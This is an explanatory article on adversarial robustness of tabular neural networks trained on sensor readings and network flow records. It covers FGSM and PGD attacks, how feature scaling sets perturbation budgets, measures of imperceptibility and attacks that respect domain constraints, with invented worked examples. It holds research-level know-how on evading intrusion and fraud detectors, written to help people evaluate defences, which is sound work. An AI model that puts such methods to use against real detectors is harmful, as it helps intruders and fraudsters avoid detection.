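# Adversarial robustness of tabular neural networks on sensor-derived numerical data

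## Tabular neural networks, sensor data and adversarial examples

Tabular data are records in rows and columns, where each column, or feature, has its own meaning, unit and range. Examples include a bank's table of loan applicants and a factory's log of motor currents. A tabular neural network takes one row and returns a class, such as "healthy" or "faulty". Someone who knows which numbers to alter, and in which direction, can sometimes change that class with alterations too small to matter if they were random. Adversarial robustness is how well the network maintains its accuracy under such deliberate changes.

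Researchers first studied adversarial examples closely in image classifiers. For tabular data, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) identifies 53 studies that introduce or apply an attack, and it describes the field as scattered. It gives the example of a fraud detector that accepts a fraudulent payment when the amount changes from 100 euros to 101. Some of the large performance losses reported are on tables of instrument readings and network measurements.

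### Sensor readings and flow records

Sensor-derived data are numerical features that instruments record, or that software computes from their recordings. A phone's accelerometer samples acceleration along three axes many times a second. Software then reduces a few seconds of samples to one row of averages, variances and frequencies, which a model uses to tell walking from climbing stairs. Software produces tables for diagnosing electric motors in much the same way, from the current the motor draws. A chemical sensor gives a voltage or resistance that changes with the gas around it. In particle physics, one row may hold the energies and angles a detector registered for a single collision. Such tables have few or no categorical columns, and their columns often contain overlapping information because many summarise the same stretch of signal.

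Computer networks produce very similar tables. A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that classifies network traffic as benign or malicious, detecting attacks such as port scans, password guessing, and floods of requests meant to overload a server. *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (Butt, Hotho and Schlör, 2026) describes how early systems matched traffic against fixed rules and struggled with attacks that no rule covered. Later systems learn from examples, and many of them use flow records, each of which is one row summarising a connection between two machines. In NetFlow, Cisco's protocol for collecting this information, the row holds the source and destination addresses, ports, protocol, packet and byte counts, duration, and control flags.

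Network flow features are not sensor readings, since a router or monitoring program produces them by counting packets and reading a clock. For a classifier, however, they are the same kind of measurement data. Durations and byte counts have units, span wide ranges and depend on one another, since more packets usually mean more bytes. One difference matters for security: a network intruder sends the traffic and can therefore influence the quantities being measured, whereas anyone who wants to falsify accelerometer readings must shake the device or tamper with the data on the way to the model.

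### From a record to the model's input

An invented flow record shows what a row looks like:

| Duration (s) | Packets | Bytes | Protocol | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 60 | 50,000 | TCP | malicious |

The first three features are numerical and the protocol is categorical. The label is the answer the model should learn to give. A neural network can only do arithmetic, so "TCP" has to be turned into numbers first. One-hot encoding does this with one column per possible value. If the table has three protocols, TCP becomes (1, 0, 0), UDP becomes (0, 1, 0) and ICMP becomes (0, 0, 1). Three columns are manageable, but a port number can take 65,536 values and would need a column for each. Butt and colleagues count such features among the basic difficulties of flow data.

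Numerical columns need rescaling, because otherwise 50,000 bytes would outweigh 8 seconds. Min-max scaling subtracts the column's smallest value in the training data and divides by the column's range. If training flows last from 0 to 20 seconds and contain up to 200 packets and 100,000 bytes, the record of 8 seconds, 60 packets and 50,000 bytes becomes (0.40, 0.30, 0.50). With the protocol added, the model receives (0.40, 0.30, 0.50, 1, 0, 0). Standardisation subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. With a mean duration of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of 3, a duration of 8 seconds becomes 1.0.

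The choice of scaling sets the unit in which all later attacks are measured. A step of 0.05 in duration is one second under the min-max scaling above and 0.15 seconds under the standardisation. Min-max scaling is also sensitive to extreme values. A single training flow of 2,000 seconds would reduce the scaled duration of the 8-second flow to 0.004.

### The model families

The simplest tabular network is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each unit applies a simple non-linear function to a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs. TabTransformer adds self-attention, which lets the representation of one feature depend on the others. It applies attention only to the categorical features and combines the results with the numerical features just before a final MLP, so its attention layers receive no input from a purely numerical sensor table. FT-Transformer turns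 every feature, numerical or categorical, into a vector and applies attention to all of them. TabNet processes each row in several steps, and at each step a learned mask selects which columns to use.

Tabular foundation models, the best known of which is TabPFN by Hollmann and colleagues, work differently. The developers train TabPFN once, in advance, on synthetic tables from simulated systems of causes and effects, and the user does not train it. The user gives it the labelled and unlabelled rows together, and it returns predictions in a single pass without changing its weights, as *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes. According to *Closing the Context Gap* (2026), the second version represented each cell of the table separately, while TabPFN-3 represents each row as one unit. The technical report for the newest version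 is *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). TabICL and Google's TabFM are also tabular foundation models.

Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, long outperformed standard deep learning on tables. According to *Closing the Context Gap*, neural networks frequently matched or beat them only once foundation models arrived. The ranking is unsettled on flow records. Butt and colleagues compared several learned representations on three NetFlow datasets, and no combination of representation and classifier performed best on all of them. On one dataset, a random forest (another ensemble of trees) had an F1 score of 0.883 with TabICL's representation and 0.882 with that of a simple autoencoder, a network that learns to compress rows and rebuild them. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught.

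### Adversarial examples and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Attacks that use such inputs against a model already in use are called evasion attacks, and they predate deep learning. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed in 2004 that linear spam filters had adversarial examples. The term "adversarial example" comes from later work by Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers.

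Let f be the classifier, x the original row and y its true label. A changed row x' is an adversarial example if f(x') ≠ y and ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single feature, so a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker move every feature by 0.05 at once. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker has to divide an ℓ2 budget among the features. Moving three features by 0.05 each gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.087. Two of the datasets in Butt and colleagues have 43 features, and moving all of them by 0.05 gives the same ℓ∞ size but an ℓ2 size of about 0.33. A value of ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and how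 the features were scaled.

The use of norms to measure perturbations in tabular data comes from work on images, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues object that in a table a norm measures only numerical closeness. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single feature, but the row then describes a different applicant, whom a lender might rightly refuse.

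Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how its output responds to each input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker without access to the target's weights can still use a transfer attack, which means building adversarial examples against a substitute model and trying them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justify it as a test of the worst case. That seems right for assessing a defence, but white-box results are less informative about real attackers, who rarely have the whole model.

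### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one formula:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

L is the loss, which training minimizes and which rises as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient with respect to the input, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Each feature therefore moves by exactly ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss, which uses the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step.

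A linear classifier on the invented flow record shows the mechanism. It ignores the protocol and computes a score from the three scaled numerical features:

s = 1.5 × duration − 2.0 × packets + 1.0 × bytes − 0.3

A positive score means "malicious". For the row (0.40, 0.30, 0.50) the score is 0.60 − 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20, so the classifier is right. For a malicious flow the usual (logistic) loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). Its gradient here is about (−0.68, +0.90, −0.45), with signs (−1, +1, −1). With ε = 0.05 the attack gives

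x' = (0.40 − 0.05, 0.30 + 0.05, 0.50 − 0.05) = (0.35, 0.35, 0.45)

and the new score is 0.525 − 0.70 + 0.45 − 0.30 = −0.025. The classifier now calls the flow benign. In the original units the flow lasts 7 seconds where it had lasted 8, and has 70 packets and 45,000 bytes where it had 60 and 50,000.

Moving each of three features up or down by 0.05 gives eight combinations, and only this one changes the answer. The next most harmful combination leaves the score at 0.075, which is still malicious. Random noise of the same size would therefore leave the answer unchanged seven times in eight, while the attacker, who can read the weights, succeeds on the first try. So a model's tolerance of ordinary measurement noise is poor evidence that it can withstand an attack.

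The number of features also matters. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225, so each additional feature with a non-zero weight lowers it further. With 43 features and weights of the same average size, the shift would be about 3.2. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes this "linear explanation" to Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, and that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' image experiments, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

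FGSM finds the most damaging change within an ℓ∞ budget if the model is linear. It can miss that change on a neural network because the gradient may change direction as the input moves. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each, so they may succeed against a network that resists FGSM. FGSM can also produce invalid rows in tabular data. Applied to the one-hot columns, it would produce a flow that is 0.95 TCP and 0.05 UDP.

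### Counting the damage

Suppose a detector classifies 950 of 1,000 test records correctly, and an attack with a stated budget changes its prediction on 570 of those. The 50 records it had wrong stay wrong. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified records, is 95%. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on the same records after the attack, is 38%. The accuracy drop is the difference, 57 percentage points. The evasion rate, the share of correctly classified records whose prediction changes, is 570 out of 950, or 60%. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which Dyrmishi and colleagues define as the share of adversarial examples that the model misclassifies. This rate is 60% if the attacker starts from the 950 correct records and 62% if the attacker starts from all 1,000.

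Accuracy needs extra care in intrusion detection because attacks are rare. Benign flows make up 88 to 96% of the three datasets in Butt and colleagues, so a program that labelled every flow benign would reach that accuracy without detecting any attacks. The same imbalance can hide successful evasion. If an intruder disguised every malicious flow from an otherwise perfect detector and left the benign ones alone, overall accuracy would fall by only 4 to 12 percentage points. The evasion rate among malicious flows is therefore more informative for an NIDS than the drop in overall accuracy.

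### Is the loss on sensor-derived data unusual?

A large drop in accuracy on a table of sensor readings could mean that such data are fragile. One plausible mechanism is that an attacker can make small changes to dozens of overlapping numerical columns, and the effects add up, as in the linear example. A table made mostly of categories has fewer columns that can be changed slightly.

But the same drop in accuracy could come from how the experimenter measured it. An ε of 0.05 may be negligible in one column and cover most of the natural variation in another. An attack that ignores the links between features may produce rows that no instrument could record. A model with 99% clean accuracy can also lose more accuracy than one with 70%. And if the attack is allowed to change only numerical columns, a model trained on mostly categorical data will appear robust because the attack could not change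 most of its inputs.

A fair comparison across datasets has to keep the attack, the scaling and the perturbation budget fixed. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) took a step in this direction by running five attacks against four models on eleven datasets, some purely numerical and some mixed. Even then, equal budgets on scaled features may not correspond to equal real-world changes, so a difference in measured robustness between two datasets may be due more to their units than to the networks trained on them.

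## Choosing the size of the perturbation, and why image settings do not carry over

For images, the choice of ε is close to routine. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Every pixel is a brightness on the same scale from 0 to 255, so the budget means the same thing for each one, a change of at most eight levels lighter or darker. Comparing the original and perturbed images side by side shows that this change is small.

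A person looking at a perturbed image can judge both whether it still means the same thing and whether it is plausible as real data. Dyrmishi and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and in a table the answers can differ. A slightly higher income may leave a loan applicant in the same risk category but contradict the expenses on the same form. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that imperceptibility is ill-defined for tables. For example, it is unclear whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, or at what amount the change would become perceptible. They also doubt that imperceptibility matters, since a fraudster who starts from a payment of $200 and gets $2,000 past the detector has no reason to care that the change is large.

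An experimenter can still apply the 8/255 setting from images to a table. On a duration feature with a range of 120 seconds, it allows a change of 3.8 seconds. Whether that is small depends on how long connections usually last.

### The same 1.2 seconds under three scalings

The example is an invented duration feature that runs from 0 to 120 seconds. About 95% of the flows last 0.2 seconds, 4% last 10 seconds and 1% last 120 seconds. The mean is 1.8 seconds and the standard deviation is 12 seconds. The table compares min-max scaling, standardisation, and a log transform, which here takes the natural logarithm of 1 + duration and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.

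| Scaling | Size of a 1.2 s increase from 0.2 s | Size of a 1.2 s increase from 10 s | Increase that ε = 0.01 allows at 0.2 s | Increase that ε = 0.01 allows at 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Standardisation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 s | 0.12 s |
| Log, then min-max | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.06 s | 0.54 s |

After min-max scaling, an ε as small as 0.01 lets the attacker lengthen a flow from 0.2 seconds to 1.4 seconds, seven times its original duration. After standardisation, the same ε allows a tenth of that change. After a log transform, it allows a larger change in seconds for long flows than for short ones.

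A log transform seems to suit a feature with such a long tail, because it prevents a few very long flows from setting the unit for all the others. But it also assumes that an attacker finds it harder to add a second to a short connection than to a long one. An intruder who waits before closing a connection can add a second to either, so a fixed limit in seconds describes that attacker better.

Outliers also affect how large a change ε allows. If the experimenter removed the longest 1% of flows before training, the standard deviation would fall from 12 seconds to about 1.9, and the largest value from 120 seconds to 10. The same ε would then allow about a sixth of the earlier change in seconds after standardisation and a twelfth after min-max scaling. A paper that reports ε and the scaling method but not how it treated outliers has not fully specified its attack.

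### How the choice can produce or hide a drop

Suppose a detector recognises port scans partly because their connections last a few hundredths of a second, while ordinary requests last about half a second. With min-max scaling and ε = 0.01, the attacker can move any scan's duration into the ordinary range, which makes the feature useless to the detector. With standardisation and the same ε, the attacker can add only 0.12 seconds, which is too little to reach that range. Even if both networks compute the same function of duration in seconds, the one with min-max scaling would show a much larger drop in accuracy under attack.

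Real results are consistent with this concern. *FraudBench* (2026) applies one ℓ∞ budget, 0.1 on standardised features, to a neural network on four fraud datasets. PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model finds rare positives without raising false alarms, fell from 0.683 to 0.598 on one dataset and from 0.626 to 0.005 on another. The second network may be far more fragile, or 0.1 standard deviations may be a far larger change in the columns it relies on. The PR-AUC figures alone do not distinguish between these explanations. The paper describes its budget as a first-order stress test and recommends later work in monetary terms.

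A drop can also disappear because the attack's step size is too small for ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in small steps and pulls the row back inside the budget after each one, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM. On standardised intrusion data, however, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found PGD weaker than FGSM at the conventional step size of 0.01, and stronger only at 0.05 or more. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, even if ε is larger. The paper recommends setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, as He and colleagues did in their benchmark.

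Comparing an attack with random noise of the same size helps to reveal a budget that is too large. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on two intrusion datasets: CIC-IDS2017, which holds labelled network flows, and N-BaIoT, which holds traffic from internet-connected devices, some of them infected. They trained a substitute network to imitate each target model, ran a form of PGD against the substitute, and then tested the perturbed rows on the target. For each attack, they also ran a control that moved every feature by a random amount between −ε and ε. The budget ε ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 standard deviations.

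On CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL had an evasion rate 35 percentage points higher than noise at ε = 0.05, but less than one point higher at ε = 0.50. The high evasion rate at the larger budget therefore reflects TabICL's sensitivity to any disturbance of that size. On N-BaIoT, the attack's advantage over noise instead grew from 0.1 points at ε = 0.05 to 51 points at ε = 0.50. Testing only the smallest budget would have made the attack look strong on CIC-IDS2017 and no better than noise on N-BaIoT.

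These results suggest a way to set ε. For each column, the experimenter first writes down, in the original unit, the largest change worth worrying about. For a sensor this might be a few times the instrument's error, and for a flow record it might be the delay or padding an intruder could add without making the attack fail. The experimenter then uses the scaling to convert these amounts into model units. If the converted amounts differ widely across columns, no single ε suits them all. If they are similar, the experimenter can test a range of budgets around that value, run the noise control at each, and report the whole curve, with ε converted to seconds, bytes or volts for the most important columns.

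### Published budgets side by side

Few studies set ε this way. He et al. first tried budgets from 0 to 1 on min-max scaled features. To compare how conspicuous the attacks were, they then fixed ε at 0.3 for FGSM, PGD and a closely related attack, because attack success most often stopped rising there. This rule makes sense for comparing attacks at full strength, but it also makes the chosen budget likely to do great damage. An ε of 0.3 allows a change of 30% of a column's range, which is not small by most standards.

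*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack system for tabular networks, allowed each numerical feature to change by 1/30 of its range. For the ordinary PGD attack used for comparison, it set the bound at 100. Work with the constrained adaptive attack (CAA) of Simonetto and colleagues commonly uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) varied CAA's budget, ε, and found that it changes robustness drastically, while the number of gradient steps has little effect on ordinary tabular models.

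Applied to the invented duration feature, these budgets come to very different amounts of time:

| Work | Budget | Scaling | Largest change in duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.3 | min-max | 36 s |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | ℓ∞, 1/30 | each feature's range | 4 s |
| *FraudBench* | ℓ∞, 0.1 | standardised | 1.2 s |
| Nassiri and colleagues | ℓ∞, 0.05 to 0.50 | standardised | 0.6 to 6 s |
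| Work with CAA | ℓ2, 0.5 | min-max assumed here | 60 s if nothing else changes |

The last row needs the most care, because an attacker has to divide an ℓ2 budget among the columns. Spread evenly over the 75 columns that Nassiri and colleagues kept from CIC-IDS2017, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.058 per column, while an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 allows a total ℓ2 change of up to 4.3. Two papers that both report a budget of 0.5 can therefore differ almost ninefold in the total change they allow, even if they scale the data the same way.

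Categorical features make the comparison harder still. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching from one category to another has a large, fixed ℓ2 size. The change from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), for example, has size √2, or about 1.41. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 therefore rules out every complete change of category but still allows substantial numerical changes.

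The studies also measure the effect of an attack differently. *FraudBench* reports PR-AUC, Nassiri and colleagues report the evasion rate among correctly classified rows, and Ben-Tov and colleagues count only misclassified rows that satisfy rules mined from the data. The attacks also had different access to the model. A drop of 40 points in one study and 10 in another is therefore no evidence that the first study's model or dataset is more fragile.

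### Four substitutes for visibility

People cannot tell by eye whether a changed row looks right, so researchers measure properties that an inconspicuous change should have. He et al. use four from their earlier work. These can be illustrated with the invented flow record from the FGSM example, in which the attack changed the scaled duration, packets and bytes from (0.40, 0.30, 0.50) to (0.35, 0.35, 0.45).

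Proximity is the distance between the two rows, usually the ℓ2 distance:

proximity = ‖x' − x‖₂

The value here is 0.087. A smaller value helps an attacker stay unnoticed, but the value depends on the scaling, as ε does.

Sparsity is the number of features that changed:

sparsity = number of features i with x'ᵢ ≠ xᵢ

Here the number of altered columns is 3. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) explains that this number matters because a table has few columns compared with the pixels in an image, so each altered column is more noticeable. The number also approximates the attacker's effort. Ben-Tov and colleagues reworked real phishing pages by hand to match their adversarial examples, and found it simpler to edit one kind of link than to alter several interdependent parts of a page.

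Sensitivity adds up the changes after dividing each by the standard deviation σᵢ of its column:

sensitivity = Σ |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| / σᵢ

A change counts for more in a column that varies little. If all three columns have a scaled standard deviation of 0.15, the sensitivity is 3 × 0.05/0.15 = 1.0.

Deviation takes account of how columns vary together. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, where V is the covariance matrix of the data, which records the spread of each column and how each pair of columns moves together:

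deviation = √((x' − x) V⁻¹ (x' − x)ᵀ)

Suppose packets and bytes have a correlation of 0.9 and duration is independent of both. The attack raised packets and lowered bytes, against the usual pattern, and its deviation is 1.53. If it had lowered both by 0.05, the deviation would be 0.48. The other three measures are the same in both cases, so only deviation shows that the first row is more unusual.

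He and colleagues call a changed row an outlier when its deviation exceeds a threshold t, the square root of a critical value of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. For three features at the 5% level, t is about 2.8, so neither row counts as an outlier. On their benchmark, the ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3 turned nearly every row of some datasets into an outlier. The threshold is more a convention than a probability, because the chi-squared rule is meant for the distance of a row from the centre of bell-shaped data, and they apply it to the distance between a changed row and its original.

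The change of 1.2 seconds in the long-tailed duration feature would count as small on all four measures, even though it makes a typical flow seven times as long. Its proximity is 0.01, its sparsity is 1, and its sensitivity and deviation are both 0.1. Sensitivity and deviation are low because the few very long flows inflate the standard deviation and the covariance. Low scores are reassuring only for columns without such tails, or after a transform that removes them.

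### Budgets that follow the data

These measures describe a perturbation after the attack. The same ideas can limit it beforehand. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual constraint on the change δ = x' − x by

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix that the experimenter chooses. With the identity matrix, the constraint is the ordinary uniform one. With a diagonal matrix, feature i can change by at most ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so a larger weight means a smaller allowance. If each weight is 1 divided by the column's range, the result is the budget of Ben-Tov and colleagues. If it is 1 divided by the standard deviation, the result is a uniform ε on standardised data. Anyone who scales a table and then applies a single ε has already chosen such a matrix, often without meaning to.

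Erdemir and colleagues tried several less arbitrary choices of Ω. One masks the features that an attacker cannot alter. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, so that changes that follow the usual correlations between features count less toward the perturbation's size than changes that go against them. Two more allow larger changes to the features most useful for the prediction, as measured by correlation with the label or by Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

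Their evidence comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made under a given budget. They tested the trained networks on malicious PDF files altered by an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in the file. The network with ordinary training detected 11.1% of the altered files, the one with a uniform budget 87.4%, and the one with a Mahalanobis budget computed from benign files 92.9%. The last two had almost the same clean accuracy and were trained with perturbations of equal average size. Since the test attack worked on real files and did not use Ω, the result is a good sign that the shaped budget is closer to what attackers do. However, the test covered only malware, and flow records may behave differently.

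Budgets of this kind have the advantage of needing only the training data, but the data don't determine every choice, including how to weight features by importance. Erdemir and colleagues let the attacker change predictive features more than others. LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues that He and colleagues describe, uses the same kind of correlation in the opposite direction. It penalizes changes to predictive features more heavily, on the grounds that people watch those features more closely. The weighting used by Erdemir and colleagues suits a defender who wants to protect the features that matter most, while LowProFool's suits an attacker who is worried that a person will inspect the data closely. Few people do so when an automatic detector processes millions of flows.

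### Budgets in cost and gain

Kireev and colleagues would drop similarity as the main constraint and ask what the change costs the attacker. Their budget is a sum of money or effort:

c(x, x') = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x'ᵢ) ≤ ε

Each feature has its own cost to change. For a numerical feature, the cost per unit can differ between increases and decreases, which no norm allows. This suits network traffic, where an intruder can usually pad a connection with extra bytes more easily than do the same work with fewer. Changing a category has a cost in the same units, so a change of protocol can be compared directly with a change of half a second.

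A second version adds the attacker's gain g(x), such as the value of the fraudulent payment. An attack is worth carrying out only if the gain minus the cost is at least a margin τ, so each record has its own budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ. With τ = 0, an attacker would spend up to $2,000 to disguise a $2,000 payment and up to $200 to disguise a $200 one.

The size of the perturbation allowed can greatly affect measured robustness. In an experiment on detecting Twitter bots, Kireev and colleagues based the cost of changes on what an attacker might pay for older accounts, likes and retweets. With a cost bound of 1,000, their attack succeeded on 80% of the correctly classified accounts, averaged over three models. When each attack could cost no more than the attacker gained from it, the success rate was 22%.

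An advantage of this approach is that the defender can interpret the budget. Kireev and colleagues argue that defenders who do not know attackers' costs can use a lower bound, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Defenders can obtain such bounds for payments and fake accounts. An extra second of connection time or a shifted accelerometer reading has no market price, so for flow records and sensor data the defender would have to estimate effort instead. Kireev and colleagues also chose modifiable features that do not depend on one another and added up their costs. In a flow record, extra packets also add bytes, so summing separate costs for packets and bytes would count the same change twice.

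### Discounting implausible rows afterwards

AURORA, a testing tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, introduce, lets each attack run and then reduces the weight of results that depend on implausible rows. It computes the distance between original and changed rows, with Euclidean distance for scaled numerical features and a count of changed positions for one-hot categories. It compares this distance with a threshold T:

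T = 2C + Σ |median of numerical feature j|

C is the number of categorical features, each of which contributes 2 because changing its category alters two one-hot positions. A result counts in full if its distance is at most the threshold T. If the distance exceeds T by e, AURORA multiplies the result by 1 − 0.9e/T when e ≤ T, and by T/(20(e − T/2)) when e is larger. The weight falls to 0.1 at a distance of 2T and then approaches zero. Rows that exceed the threshold and contain invalid categories incur an extra distance penalty.

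Silva and colleagues tested the tool on CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree model, with four features of network flows. Without restrictions, HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that may hold only 0 or 1. The distance was 147.22 against a threshold of 4.03, which gives a weight of about 0.0014 and an adjusted rate of 0.12%. A restricted version, which rounded the changed rows to valid categories, changed 42.9% of predictions, and the adjustment did not lower that rate.

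The tool then averages the adjusted rates with the relative loss of accuracy and subtracts the result from 100 to obtain a robustness score. The adjustment usefully prevents impossible rows from counting as successful attacks, whichever attack produced them, but it can also make a model look more robust than it is. With the restricted attacks and one designed for tables, CatBoost scored 65 on average and 13 against the strongest attack. With the unrestricted attacks, it scored 83 and 73 because their results were heavily discounted. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could mistake such a model for a robust one when the high score is due to a flawed test.

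The threshold is also debatable. In this experiment nearly all of it came from the two categorical features, protocol and connection state. The restricted HopSkipJump attack had a distance of 4.0, the same as changing both of them, and still received full weight. Yet a flow with a new protocol and a new state is hardly a small variation on the old one. On a purely numerical table C is zero and only the medians remain. The invented duration feature has a median of 0.2 seconds, or 0.0017 after min-max scaling, so on its own it would give the 1.2-second change a weight of about 1%. That is a sensible result, which none of the four measures of visibility gave. But many flow features, such as counts of rare control flags, have a median of exactly zero. If every numerical column had a zero median, T would be zero and even the smallest change would receive no weight.

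## Choosing an attack that respects the structure of a table

Discounting implausible rows after an attack removes false successes, but it doesn't show whether some valid row would have fooled the model. Testing that requires an attack that searches only for valid rows. The attack must also be strong, because a weak one will find few valid rows that fool the model, and the model will look robust when it is not.

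### Projected gradient descent and the rows it produces

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step version of FGSM, is the usual starting point. Each step computes

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α·sign(∇L(x^t)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the row to the nearest point inside the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each feature so that it stays within ε of its original value.

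Suppose an invented flow has a mean packet size of 840 bytes, a largest packet of 900 bytes, and two packets with the flag that closes a connection. In the training data, packet sizes run from 0 to 1,500 bytes and the flag count from 0 to 10, so the scaled row is (0.56, 0.60, 0.20). Suppose also that the loss rises when the mean goes up, the maximum goes down and the count goes up. With α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, PGD takes these steps:

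| Step | Mean size | Largest size | Flag count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 3, before projection | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 3, after projection | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| In original units | 915 bytes | 825 bytes | 2.5 packets |

No real flow could have these values, even though no feature has moved by more than 5% of its range. The average packet size is larger than the maximum, and the packet count is not a whole number. A simple validity check could reject the row before it reached the model.

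Real tables have the same problem. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran PGD against a neural network that scores loan applications. PGD changed the prediction for 22.2% of the rows, but none of the changed rows satisfied all the rules of the table. The researchers then tried to correct the PGD results with a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. It found a nearby valid row for 2.43% of the applications, but the network classified all of those rows correctly, so none was a successful attack.

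### Domain constraints

Domain constraints are the rules that a valid record must satisfy. Let Ω be the set of rules for a table, and write x ⊨ Ω if the row x satisfies all of them. The attacker may then use only the changes in the set

Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω}

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of constraint, which the invented flow can illustrate:

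| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The attacker cannot change the feature | server port = original server port |
| Boundary | The value stays within limits | largest packet ≤ 1,500 bytes |
| Type | The value is continuous, whole or categorical | flag count ∈ {0, 1, 2, …} |
| Relation | Several features must agree | mean size ≤ largest size |

Relations are the hardest to satisfy. Some are logical, as Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, illustrate with the rule that only TCP flows can have TCP flags. Others are exact formulas. In the loan data, the monthly instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the number of months T:

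I = L·R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

An attack that changes the loan amount and leaves the instalment alone has produced an impossible application.

To use such rules in an attack, Simonetto and colleagues turn each one into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. The rule a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and a = b becomes |a − b|. They add the penalties of two rules when a row must satisfy both, and take the smaller penalty when satisfying either is enough. The PGD row above breaks the rule mean ≤ maximum, with a penalty of 0.61 − 0.55 = 0.06.

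### Putting the rules into the gradient

Constrained PGD (CPGD) subtracts the penalties from the loss and follows the gradient of the result:

L'(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω), summed over all rules ω in Ω

In the invented example, PGD first breaks the rule at step 2, when the mean is 0.60 and the maximum is 0.56. The penalty now pushes the mean down and the maximum up, each with a gradient of size 1. If the loss gradients point the other way with sizes 0.4 and 0.3, the penalty outweighs them, and the next step brings both features back to 0.58. If the loss gradients are larger than 1, the attack keeps breaking the rule. CPGD has to balance fooling the model against keeping the row valid, and it often fails at both. On the loan network, it found valid adversarial rows for only 9.85% of the applications.

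Constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps this loss but adds a repair operator. After each gradient step, the operator enforces the rules that set one feature equal to a formula. If the attack raises the mean packet size from 840 to 855 bytes in a flow of 60 packets, the repair sets the total to 51,300 bytes. The attack still relies on the penalty for inequalities such as "mean size ≤ largest size". An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), also describes rounding whole-number features back towards their original values, so that 2.5 packets would become 2.

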